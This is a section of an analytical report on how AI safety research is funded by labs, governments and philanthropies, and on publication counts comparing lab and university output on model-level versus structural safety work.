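### Internal budgets

Internal budgets are probably the largest channel for safety funding, and the one with the least public information. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba credits AI companies with investing substantial resources in model safety but gives no figure. A safety team of 50 people, at $500,000 per person, would cost $25 million a year, which is more than most labs' published grant programmes offer in total.

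Even full accounts would not settle which spending counts as safety. Much safety training also helps sales, so a lab could reasonably book the cost as safety or as product development. The accounts would also miss some structural measures, such as postponing a launch for safety reasons, because no one records the lost sales as a grant.

### Direct grants and credits

OpenAI's superalignment grants are an early example. In December 2023 the company partnered with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, to offer $10 million for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The topics it suggested all concerned the models themselves, such as how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one and how to interpret what happens inside a model.

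Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI fund research together through the AI Safety Fund, which began in 2023 with over $10 million. Philanthropies such as the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences also paid into it. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran the fund until 2025, when the labs' industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, took over. The fund belongs with direct grants because no government takes part in it, though some of its money is philanthropic.

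According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund itself approached the researchers who received its first grants. They worked on evaluations, benchmarks and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The fund paid only for research on models that companies had already deployed.

Later rounds had open calls, and one of them shows why a coder has to read past the headings. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on AI agents, sought cryptographic identities for agents, ways to trace changes to a system, and methods for detecting odd behaviour. These requests appeared in sections on "agent governance infrastructure" and on oversight and accountability, which sound structural. The suggested reading included a legal scholar's paper on governing agents, but only technical projects were eligible, with budgets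 of up to $500,000.

The AI Safety Fund set the same condition in a second *RFP* (2024), on biosecurity. It offered $350,000 to $600,000 for tests of whether models help people make biological weapons, for removing dangerous knowledge from models, and for safeguards that users can't remove. A plan for making labs liable for biological weapons could not have won either competition.

Both calls included a promise that critics of the fund's donors could win money. The promise protects against outcome bias, since a grantee can report that OpenAI's model failed a test. It does little about agenda bias when the fund has already chosen which questions are eligible.

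The funded projects match the calls for proposals. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals and given more than $5 million in total. Judging by their titles, ten are model-level, including monitors for scheming AI agents, automated red-teaming and several benchmarks. The eleventh, a California Institute of Technology project on detecting biological threats, falls outside the three levels. Of the ten, the University of Toronto's project on sanctions in "regulating" groups of AI agents has the most structural title, but the rules it studies apply among AI agents, not to companies.

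OpenAI has paid for some structural work. In 2023 its nonprofit, which controlled the company, gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to decide how AI systems should behave. This counts as structural because it changes who sets the rules, though OpenAI remained free to ignore the results. The total was a tenth of the superalignment grants. The programme is the clearest counter-example among these grants, but it did not concern liability, licensing or limits on deployment.

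OpenAI has also funded research on users' wellbeing. In December 2025 it offered up to $2 million for studies of AI and mental health, including how well models recognise distress in different cultures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the company pledged another $2 million for research on children and AI, on terms that leave the conclusions to the researchers. A study of distressed users could support any of the three levels, because it might lead to retraining, a warning or an age limit, so a coder should wait for the funded projects before assigning a level.

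In-kind support narrows the range of topics further. The AI company Thinking Machines offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for retraining models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). It suggested four topics, all model-level: filtering dangerous material out of training data, making safeguards survive later retraining, detecting models that game their tests, and estimating how much harm a released model could do. The company invited other ideas too, but Tinker credits wouldn't help, for example, an economist studying liability insurance. Such an offer can therefore lead to industrial selection even if the company doesn't favor any topic.

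The value of credits is also hard to state, because a lab prices them at what customers pay, which may be far above what the computing costs the lab. In October 2026 Nvidia committed $250 million of computing, by its own valuation, over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia sells chips to labs, so it shares their interest in growing sales, and any total of lab funding depends heavily on whether Nvidia is counted as a lab.

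Some in-kind programmes are not research funding. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes AI tools, training and technical help for operators of essential services. Counting that US$1 billion as safety research would add an entry far larger than any other in the table.

### Funds pooled with governments

The Alignment Project is the main fund that labs share with governments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the total has reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and that the first round supports 60 projects. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and several public bodies and philanthropies also back the fund. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation in the coalition, put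 Amazon's contribution at up to £5 million in cloud credits.

In *Our priority research areas*, AISI called for research on preventing AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and on designing systems that don't try. Both problems concern how the system behaves, so the call is model-level. AISI welcomed many disciplines, including economics, but *Economic Theory and Game Theory* invited economists to study incentives for AI agents rather than for the companies that build them.

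One award funds the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris to study how AI systems adapt to users and what happens when designers make them forget things. They also plan to design institutions and "rules of the game" around deployed AI systems, and to give policymakers tools for governing them. That work could be a separate project, so the award should be coded as both structural and model-level.

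OpenAI's money cannot have shaped the call, because applications closed on 10 September 2025 and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates from February 2026. A government had already chosen the programme's model-level agenda when OpenAI joined. This is evidence about which programmes OpenAI likes to support, and that a public body can arrive at the same agenda without OpenAI's money. But Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the start, and AISI pointed applicants to lists of open problems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so labs can influence a call through their published ideas as well as their funding.

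Pooling may still change what a government funds. If a lab adds £5.6 million to a public alignment fund, the government can fund more alignment research, or spend less of its own money there and more on something else. *Strengthening AI resilience* describes a separate programme AISI has run, with 20 grants of up to £200,000 each to protect infrastructure and other social systems from AI risks. Those grants would total at most £4 million, compared with £27 million for alignment. AISI said on *The Alignment Project*'s website that it was unlikely to run a similar alignment programme in 2026.

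Manifund reports that Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm, two philanthropies and the British government's research agency ARIA offered a smaller pool of up to $10 million for work on safety when many AI agents interact. The subject is presumably model-level, though economists who study markets and institutions could also contribute.

### The OpenAI Foundation

Lab-derived philanthropy is harder to classify because the donors are further from the lab. The OpenAI Foundation is the closest. Its money comes from its stake in OpenAI, and Zaremba runs its AI Resilience programme. The foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026) that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year on medicine, jobs, community programmes and AI resilience.

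Zaremba wrote in June that the resilience programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants for work on biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Defences against engineered pandemics and hackers mostly fall outside the three levels. Model safety includes training research, independent testing and industry standards. The standards are structural measures, although companies may be free to ignore them. Research on young people could inform product design, schools' policies or parents' decisions.

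His essay compares AI with fire and electricity, which became safe partly through building codes and the National Electrical Code, and many governments made such codes binding. None of his four areas is devoted to the equivalent for AI, although he calls for public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy models safely. The OpenAI Foundation describes the programme on its website as support for "practical technical solutions". It had not published its list of resilience grants by November 2026, so outsiders could not yet check how much of the $130 million went to structural work.

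The foundation's community grants are easier to trace. Its People-First AI Fund gave $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits in 2025, then another $9.5 million in a second wave. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced a further $50 million for 163 organisations. WTOP, an American news station, described the 2025 grants as supporting AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity. AI literacy is a user-level measure, but the grants are unrestricted, and many recipients are exploring how AI can help them deliver services or make art. Counting the whole fund as user-level safety would overstate spending on such measures, so the fund is best left out of the research total.

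### Coefficient Giving and other philanthropies

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is far larger. Most of its money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, up more than 50%. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that over $200 million of this came from other donors. By Manifund's count, the two Coefficient funds that cover AI safety gave about $409 million in 2025. Coefficient planned to allocate $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026.

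Whether this money counts as lab-derived depends on the definition. Facebook's parent company, Meta, now develops frontier models, so a strict definition could include the couple's original Facebook fortune. Moskovitz also took part in Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Press reports in 2025 valued the couple's Anthropic stake at about $500 million and said they had moved it into a nonprofit. They would therefore not profit personally if Anthropic's value rose, but the causes they support would still have more money. Open Philanthropy also has personal ties to Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

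In October 2026 Coefficient announced a stricter policy for new investments. By default, it and the couple's foundation will donate their shares in the AI companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient says the policy is meant to keep its funding of AI policy independent of the companies that AI policy would affect. Because a malaria charity has no say in AI policy, this separates the funding from the companies more clearly than holding the shares in a nonprofit that funds AI work.

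Coefficient has funded structural research. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it ran a call for work on AI governance alongside its *Request for Proposals* on technical safety. The governance call was open only to work that bears on global catastrophes, so a study of whether liability reduces emotional dependence on chatbots would probably not have qualified. This restriction also sets the research agenda, but it follows from the funder's interest in catastrophes and has no obvious link to labs' sales.

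The Survival and Flourishing Fund is stronger counter-evidence. Its main donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round. Yet his funding priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development, off-switches, and committees that can veto projects. He has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for inspections between rival labs. In the fund's main 2026 round, he is providing $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. At least one donor with a large stake in a lab is therefore paying for measures that could reduce the lab's sales. However, someone would have to code the round's 115 grants to find out how much money went to Tallinn's stated priorities.

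For comparison, the investigator needs funders whose money does not come from AI labs. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and planned to mobilise about $100 million in 2026. It supports the European team of the Institute for Law & AI and a think tank on international governance, and is considering work on the oversight of AI companies. Ten American foundations launched Humanity AI in 2025 with $500 million to spend over five years. It concentrates on AI's effects on democracy, work, education, culture and security.

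No large foundation is likely to be completely free of financial ties to AI companies, because any broad portfolio of shares includes Microsoft and Alphabet. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and also gave to the labs' AI Safety Fund. A more serious problem is that these funders chose their missions for their own reasons. If Astralis spends more on law than OpenAI does, lab money may explain the difference, or Astralis may have set out to fund governance.

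By Manifund's estimates, the 13 funders in its main table expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, a total that includes some double-counting. Coefficient accounts for more than half of that, the OpenAI Foundation for about 14% and Astralis for about 5%. Labs' direct research grants are tiny by comparison. If company money is influencing what outside researchers study, philanthropy that draws on AI fortunes has far more power to do so than those grants.

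That power could soon grow. In September 2026 Berger told Smith that new giving might reach "$40-ish billion" a year if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. The figure is based on an estimate that the listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets, and assumes that donors spend a tenth of it each year. The projection covers all causes, but if just 1% went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, about as much as Coefficient's two funds gave in 2025. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. If so, a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budgets of both the companies and their critics.

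### The structural share

The table brings the main programmes together. "Outside" means that a grant fits none of the three levels.

| Programme | Channel | Amount | Date | What the funder asked for | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI superalignment grants | Direct | $10m | 2023 | Control of very capable models | Model |
| OpenAI public-input grants | Direct | $1m, 10 teams | 2023 | Ways for the public to set rules for AI | Structural, voluntary |
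| AI Safety Fund, latest round | Direct | Over $5m, 11 projects | 2025 | Technical work on agents, biology and cybersecurity | Model; one project outside |
| OpenAI mental-health grants | Direct | Up to $2m | 2025 | Studies of AI and distress | Open until projects are known |
| Thinking Machines credits | In-kind | Up to $50,000 per grant | 2026 | Safety of models that anyone can download | Model |
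| Alignment Project | Pooled | £27m, 60 projects | 2026 | Preventing dangerous behaviour by AI | Model; one project also structural |
| Multi-agent safety call | Pooled | Up to $10m | 2026 | Safety of interacting AI agents | Probably model |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI Resilience | Philanthropy | Over $130m | 2026 | Biology, cybersecurity, model safety, young people | Mixed; grants unpublished |
| People-First AI Fund | Philanthropy | $50m, 163 groups | 2026 | Community uses of AI | Mostly outside; some user |
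| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Philanthropy | $63m, 115 grants | 2026 | Survival and flourishing, including limits on AI | Mixed |

The structural share of a channel is the proportion of its coded money that goes to structural work:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the amount of grant $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for a structural grant, 0.5 for a grant with a structural code and one other code, and 0 for the rest.

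The four cash programmes in the direct channel total $18 million. If the mental-health grants contain no structural projects, only the $1 million for public input is structural, so the structural share is 1/18, or 5.6%. In the pooled channel, the Alignment Project has awarded £27 million in grants of at most £1 million each. Bergemann and Morris's project therefore counts for at most £0.5 million after halving, which makes the structural share at most 0.5/27, or 1.9%. The multi-agent call is excluded until the funders announce winners.

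| Channel | Coded money | Structural money | Structural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal budgets | Unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |
| Direct grants | $18m | $1m | 5.6% |
| Pooled with governments | £27m | At most £0.5m | At most 1.9% |
| Lab-derived philanthropy | Not yet coded | Unknown | Unknown |

Both known shares are low, but they depend on very few grants. The public-input grants could arguably be coded as model-level, because OpenAI would use the public's rules to train its models. Recoding that one programme would reduce the direct share from 5.6% to zero. Treating Nvidia as a lab and accepting its valuation of its computing would instead raise the direct total to $268 million and reduce the share to 0.4%.

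Double-counting has a similar effect. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project is worth about $7.6 million at $1.35 to the pound. An analyst working from an OpenAI announcement could enter it as a direct grant, then count it again by entering the whole £27 million under the pooled fund. This would raise the direct total to $25.6 million and lower the direct share from 5.6% to 3.9%, even though actual spending had not changed.

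The OpenAI Foundation's grants could change the results much more. Suppose half of its $130 million goes to biological and cyber defences, which fall outside the levels, and the other half goes to model safety and young people, including one $20 million grant for a new body that tests AI models. If the body only writes reports, the grant is model-level and the structural share is zero. If the law forbids companies to release a model that fails the tests, the grant might count as fully structural, and the share rises to 15%. Leaving the biological and cyber grants out of the total raises it to 31%. An analyst should therefore publish the coded list and show the result with and without its largest grants.

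Counting projects as well as money keeps one large grant from dominating the results. None of the AI Safety Fund's latest 11 projects is structural. The count here includes one structural project from the Alignment Project, but its full list of 60 would need the same check before anyone relied on that number.

Structural research may also receive a low share of funding because it costs less. Training and testing models takes expensive computing, while a law professor may need only a salary and a research assistant. If a funder supports ten technical projects at $500,000 each and ten legal ones at $100,000 each, half of its projects are structural, but they receive only 17% of its money. Comparing funders accounts for this difference in cost, because they all face the same prices.

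The categories matter as much as the arithmetic. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's grants for technical alignment and oversight at about $12 million in 2024. For 2025, Coefficient gave a figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field. The organisation did grow, but most of that apparent thirtyfold rise probably comes from the wider category. (Open Philanthropy was also the main funder of Transformer, a news outlet on AI, as the article disclosed.)

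### Gifts and rejected applications

A company can support research without a call for proposals. It can make an unrestricted gift to a professor's lab, sponsor a conference, or give a researcher early access to a model after an exchange of emails. Some of this support may well go to structural work, since companies have long given to university centres on law and technology. The lack of a published call from AI companies for research on liability is therefore weak evidence that they never fund it.

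Rejected applications would be the most informative missing data. The Alignment Project received over 800 applications, invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60. If 200 of the applications had concerned regulation of AI companies, the shortage of funded work on that subject would look like the result of reviewers applying the scope that AISI announced. If only five had, the shortage would have begun earlier, with what researchers thought worth proposing. Even the funder's files don't record researchers who read a technical call and decided not to apply, though they may still publish the work with other money or none.

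## Counting what labs and universities publish

Publications include research that no grant paid for, which grant records miss. A publication count sorts papers by topic, then compares those by lab employees with those by university researchers. If working for a lab draws people away from structural measures, structural papers should make up a smaller share of the labs' output than of similar university researchers' output. None of the large counts so far makes exactly that comparison, but several come close enough to be useful.

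### How a count works

The analyst first chooses institutions and a database of papers. Labs are hard to cover because they put much of their research on their own websites. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large free catalogue of research, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's papers from the companies' websites. They did not do the same for Meta, so they warn that their sample probably understates company research.

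The definition of safety research can determine the result of a count. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. It defined safety narrowly, as most labs' safety frameworks do, to cover misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Papers on discrimination, privacy and unaccountable decisions were classed separately as ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only 28 were on technical governance and policy. The 4,226 ethics papers included 183 on governance and law and 178 on auditing.

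An analyst who searched only the safety class would therefore miss most of the conference papers on regulation. Silva deliberately used the narrow definition to show what it leaves out. None of the safety papers named Black communities, although other researchers have documented many ways AI harms those communities. A study of funding should use a broad definition, because a law professor who writes about liability for chatbots may never use the word "safety".

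The third step is to classify the papers. With tens of thousands to sort, analysts now give each title and abstract to a language model, then check its work. Silva ran a sample through a second model from a different developer. The two models agreed almost perfectly on which papers to keep as safety or ethics research (kappa 0.89). They agreed less well on whether safety or ethics was a main aim or a side note, with 85% agreement but a kappa of only 0.46, because most papers passed this test. One of the study's authors labelled all 131 disputed items by hand and sided with the main model on 96 of them.

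The analyst must also decide how to credit papers with authors at several institutions. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), a count posted on the forum LessWrong, Google DeepMind has 42 safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences if only papers led by its researchers count, and 107 if a single DeepMind author is enough. Strauss and colleagues used fractional credit, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, adds half a paper to OpenAI's total. This method avoids counting a paper twice, but it can understate a lab's influence when its one author supplied the model that the other authors studied.

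Finally, the analyst compares shares, because universities publish more papers than labs on almost everything. For rare topics, a rate per 1,000 papers is easier to read than a percentage:

$$R = 1000 \times \frac{\text{credited papers on the topic}}{\text{all credited papers}}$$

### Five companies and six universities

Strauss and colleagues made the most direct comparison of companies with universities. They compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington. The researchers work on the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit. Three philanthropies fund the project: the Omidyar Network, the Sloan Foundation and the McGovern Foundation.

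Strauss and colleagues gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". They cut the sample roughly in half by searching for words such as "risk", "fairness" and "benchmarking". An OpenAI model then judged which of the remaining papers concerned safety and reliability. That left 1,178 papers, 383 from companies and 795 from universities, which the model sorted into eight categories. The researchers call the model o3-mini in one place, o4-mini in another and GPT-4o-mini in a third, and they report no test of its agreement with human coders.

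With fractional credit, the companies published 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities published 3,578. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the company papers and 12% of the university papers, so there is no sign here that companies neglect safety research in general. Most of the companies' safety work was on testing models and on alignment (training models to behave as people intend). Policy and governance was a low priority for the companies throughout the period.

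Strauss and colleagues also searched the full sample for eight topics that matter once a product is in use. They found these topics in 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%). The table shows their counts as rates.

| Topic | Examples of search terms | Company papers | University papers | Company rate per 1,000 | University rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Hallucinations, coding errors | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
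| Medical | Hospital, clinician | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Finance | Finance, financial | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Misinformation | Disinformation, phishing, spam | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Disclosure | Audits, model cards | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Behavioural | Sycophancy, persuasion, addictive | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Commercial | Advertisements, hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | Copyright violations, data attribution | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

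Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate and about misinformation at roughly a third of the universities' rate. They published 8 papers on misinformation, and would have published about 23 at the universities' rate. The difference makes commercial sense, because customers complain about a chatbot that invents facts, which is a faulty product, while phishing emails and false news stories mostly hurt people who are not the company's customers.

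The behavioural topics don't fit this explanation. They are the closest to the emotional dependence discussed earlier, and a company that profits from long conversations has an obvious reason to avoid them. Yet they made up about 4 of every 1,000 papers in both groups. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots, though lawsuits had already raised both problems. Employment at a lab can't explain why university researchers also published so little on these topics. They may have lacked the companies' usage records.

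Some of the other gaps are also weaker evidence than they look. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were about safety. Most of the rest presumably applied models to tasks such as reading patient records or forecasting prices. Several of the universities have medical schools and work closely with hospitals, which would produce a gap in medical papers even without a commercial motive. Google DeepMind wrote 969 of the 1,527 company papers, so the "company" rates largely describe one company. The company counts are also small, and each extra paper raises a rate by about 0.7 per 1,000.

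### Papers and citations

Strauss and colleagues put more weight on citations than on the number of papers. The companies wrote 30% of the papers but received 60% of the citations. Their papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. After adjusting for topic, a company paper still had about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, while a university paper had a 1% or 2% chance.

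When citations are counted instead of papers, the gap between companies and universities on medical topics almost disappears. Medical papers received about 10 of every 1,000 citations to company research and 11 of every 1,000 to university research. The gap on misinformation widens slightly, to 5 for companies and 18 for universities. Companies move ahead on behavioural topics, with 5 to the universities' 3, probably because of a few well-known papers by Anthropic researchers on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

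Citation totals depend heavily on a few papers. The sample omits the roughly 13,000 citations to OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. All of OpenAI's other papers had 17,709 citations in total. Paper counts are steadier and better measure what researchers chose to work on. Citations are more relevant to industrial selection, because a young researcher looking for a topic is likely to start with the most cited papers.

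### Research that labs don't publish

Outsiders can't count research that labs keep to themselves. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and they cite press reports that the company had slowed publication to protect its competitive position.

If companies hold back commercial research more often than safety research, safety will make up a larger share of the research they publish than of the research they do. The gap between 16% and 12% would vanish if the five companies had withheld about 560 papers on other subjects over the five years. That is a lot, but not implausible for companies of this size. Commenters on another LessWrong post, *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, made a similar objection to a count of labs' own publications, saying that labs don't publish most of their work on making language models more capable.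 They also listed many Anthropic safety posts that the count had missed.

Safety research can also stay private. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that publishing a defence may help attackers defeat it, and that a safety technique may be commercially valuable. Sometimes nobody at the company wants to spend weeks writing a paper. Structural work is probably under-counted too, since a lab's policy staff write memos and comments on draft laws more often than conference papers.

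### What the labs' own incentives favour

Delaney and colleagues studied the topics of labs' safety papers in more detail. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if one of the companies posted it on its website or employed its first author. They sorted the papers by hand and used a language model to check the result.

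The largest group, 39%, was about improving the use of human feedback in training. Another 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. The next table compares the labs' papers with the 2,328 safety papers that *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found at three conferences, regardless of who wrote them. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and some categories had to be merged.

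| Topic | Three labs, 2022–24 | Three conferences, 2019–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, alignment training and oversight | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness and red-teaming | 13% | 25% |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11% | 2% |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0% | 2% |
| Model organisms | 1% | 0.2% |
| Control of untrusted models | 0% | 0.4% |

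To explain the labs' priorities, Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives: protecting the company's reputation, complying with regulation, and making the product more useful. Human feedback serves all three. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers makes it much more helpful and less likely to insult a customer or explain how to commit a crime. The labs' larger share for this topic fits that explanation.

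Only 3 of the 80 papers were about power-seeking, the possible tendency of AI systems to gather resources and resist control. The danger is mostly in the future, so working on it does little for a company's reputation now. Some remedies would also make AI agents worse at pursuing goals over a long period, an ability customers will pay for.

Labs have conflicting incentives on other topics. Interpretability research might help a lab build better models, but it could also lead governments to require explanations they had previously thought impossible. Labs have good reason to develop safety evaluations, because regulators increasingly ask for them, but they also have reason to make the evaluations easy to pass.

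All of these topics are model-level. If Delaney and colleagues are right, self-interest shapes the choice among model-level measures, and a study that counted only structural papers would miss this influence. But they inferred the incentives from the companies' position, without interviewing anyone about how labs choose projects. They also set aside the personal values of founders and staff, which they accept may matter.

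They predicted that labs would continue to neglect three areas: safety by design, which includes mathematical proofs that a system will behave in certain ways; interactions between AI systems; and model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. In the conference figures, papers on interacting systems and model organisms are rare among all authors, so the absence of these two topics from the labs' list is poor evidence of a commercial motive.

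This count cannot test the claim about structural measures. Delaney and colleagues covered only technical research on developing safe AI, so they would have excluded any study of licensing, regardless of who wrote it. They also excluded corrections to systems already in use, efforts to make society more resilient, and technical work that supports governance.

### Newer counts

The two 2026 counts cover everyone who publishes at the main conferences and include governance papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* classified all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. BlueDot Impact, which Coefficient Giving funds, supported the project. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Only 26 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 1.1%, were on policy and governance.

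Silva's figure for governance was 1.3%, and 72% of Silva's safety papers were on interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training, which are all model-level topics. Both projects used DeepSeek models to classify papers from overlapping sets of conferences, so their results support each other less than they seem to.

Silva also recorded the kind of evidence each paper used. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated scores, such as benchmark results. Only 1.1% studied people and 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems, compared with 10.5% and 4.8% of ethics papers. Researchers need evidence from people or deployed systems to find out whether an age limit or a break reminder works, so these conferences probably publish even fewer tests of structural and user-level measures than proposals for them.

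Most of these safety papers do not come from labs. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* traced about 600 of the 2,328 to a known safety organisation or funder, including the labs. For 2026, it traced 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available. The search used a fixed list of organisations, missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, and was not designed to find every company grant. Still, the concentration on models extends well beyond researchers with a visible tie to a lab. Lab money may have helped make work on models popular, or machine learning conferences may attract people who like that work.

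Neither project reports how many of the governance papers came from labs, and the answer would not settle much. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appear on at most 232 of the 2,328 safety papers. If their researchers wrote about governance as often as everyone else, they should have about 2.6 such papers. Even if they had none, that could easily be luck. The probability of finding no governance papers among 232, when the true rate is 1.1%, is

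$$(1 - 0.011)^{232} \approx 0.08$$

An analyst would need about 2,300 papers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 1% and 2%. Labs will take years to publish that many papers at conferences alone.

### Where the law papers are

The remedy is to search law reviews, policy and economics journals, and think tank reports, where structural research is published. Strauss and colleagues searched a database that includes journals, but they included only papers that mentioned language models or a similar term in the title or abstract. An article called "Licensing Artificial Intelligence" could easily have been excluded. Carnegie Mellon and MIT, two of the six universities in their study, supplied 42% of the university papers, and neither has a law school.

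Including law journals would add far more university papers than lab papers and would probably widen the gap in structural work. To control for discipline, an analyst would compare lab engineers with university engineers, and lab-funded law professors with other law professors.

Labs do publish some structural research. Strauss and colleagues mention a 2019 OpenAI report on release strategies, which examined the staged release of a language model. They also cite papers by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield on regulatory markets, in which governments would require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which had authors from several labs, discussed licensing. These examples are too few to show how often labs publish such research, but they do show that lab employees sometimes publish on rules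 that would bind their employers.

The topics in Strauss and colleagues' table are not a reliable proxy for structural measures. A paper that measures how often a chatbot gives clinicians the wrong dose is about deployment, but the likely remedy is a better model. A proposal to license the training of large models is structural but contains none of the search terms. Disclosure is the closest topic because it includes audits and testing standards, and the companies' rate for it is slightly higher than the universities'. This is weak evidence against the claim, since it is based on 7 company papers, some of which may only describe how a company documents its own models.

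### How narrow company research is

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), a much larger study, seems at first to contradict the finding that companies do proportionally more safety research. Ahmed, Das and colleagues examined about 680,000 papers by companies with at least one AI patent and 5.3 million by the 100 leading American universities, all from 2010 to 2022. They looked for "responsible AI" research, meaning work on the ethical, social and legal side of AI.

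Only 34.5% of the companies that published any AI research had published on responsible AI. Leading companies produced much less of it than expected from their other AI research, and less than leading universities did. The companies were prominent at the main AI conferences but much less so at conferences on responsible AI. Company papers also covered fewer topics and mentioned moral questions and environmental damage less often. The companies' patents rarely cited responsible AI research.

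The two studies are compatible because they define their subject differently. Strauss and colleagues count testing and alignment as safety, and these dominate the companies' output. Ahmed and colleagues treat social and legal questions as central, and companies do less work on those. Together the studies suggest that companies publish a good deal about how models behave and relatively little about how AI affects society.

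Agenda bias would produce this pattern, but most of the companies in the larger study are not labs, and a manufacturer with one patent on machine vision has little reason to publish on ethics. Ahmed and colleagues also found wide differences between companies, with some publishing as much responsible AI research as elite universities. They name Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies doing substantial work, though the research they cite is mostly on training, interpretability and evaluation. Their data end in 2022, before chatbots had a mass market.

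### Employment is not funding

All these comparisons sort authors by employer, a method many studies have used to measure industry's role in AI research. Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues (2025), in *Irresponsible AI*, report earlier findings that the proportion of highly cited ICML and NeurIPS papers with an author from a big technology company rose from 13% in 2008–09 to 47% in 2018–19. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, found that 44 of 100 randomly sampled papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing, had at least one company author.

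Aitken and colleagues point out that an author with only a university post may still have company funding, so their 44% is a lower bound on industry's presence. They also found that 87 of the 100 papers used a model someone else had already trained, and that companies had made most of the recent models. A researcher who depends on a company's free model may not appear in any record of that company's grants.

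Sorting papers by employer can hide the effect of funding. Suppose structural work makes up 20% of the papers by independent university researchers, but only 10% of those by lab employees and by professors with lab grants. If the professors with lab grants write 40% of the university papers, the university average is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%. An analyst comparing labs with universities would see a gap of six points instead of ten, because the university average includes lab-funded work. Sorting university authors by their funding ties would avoid this.

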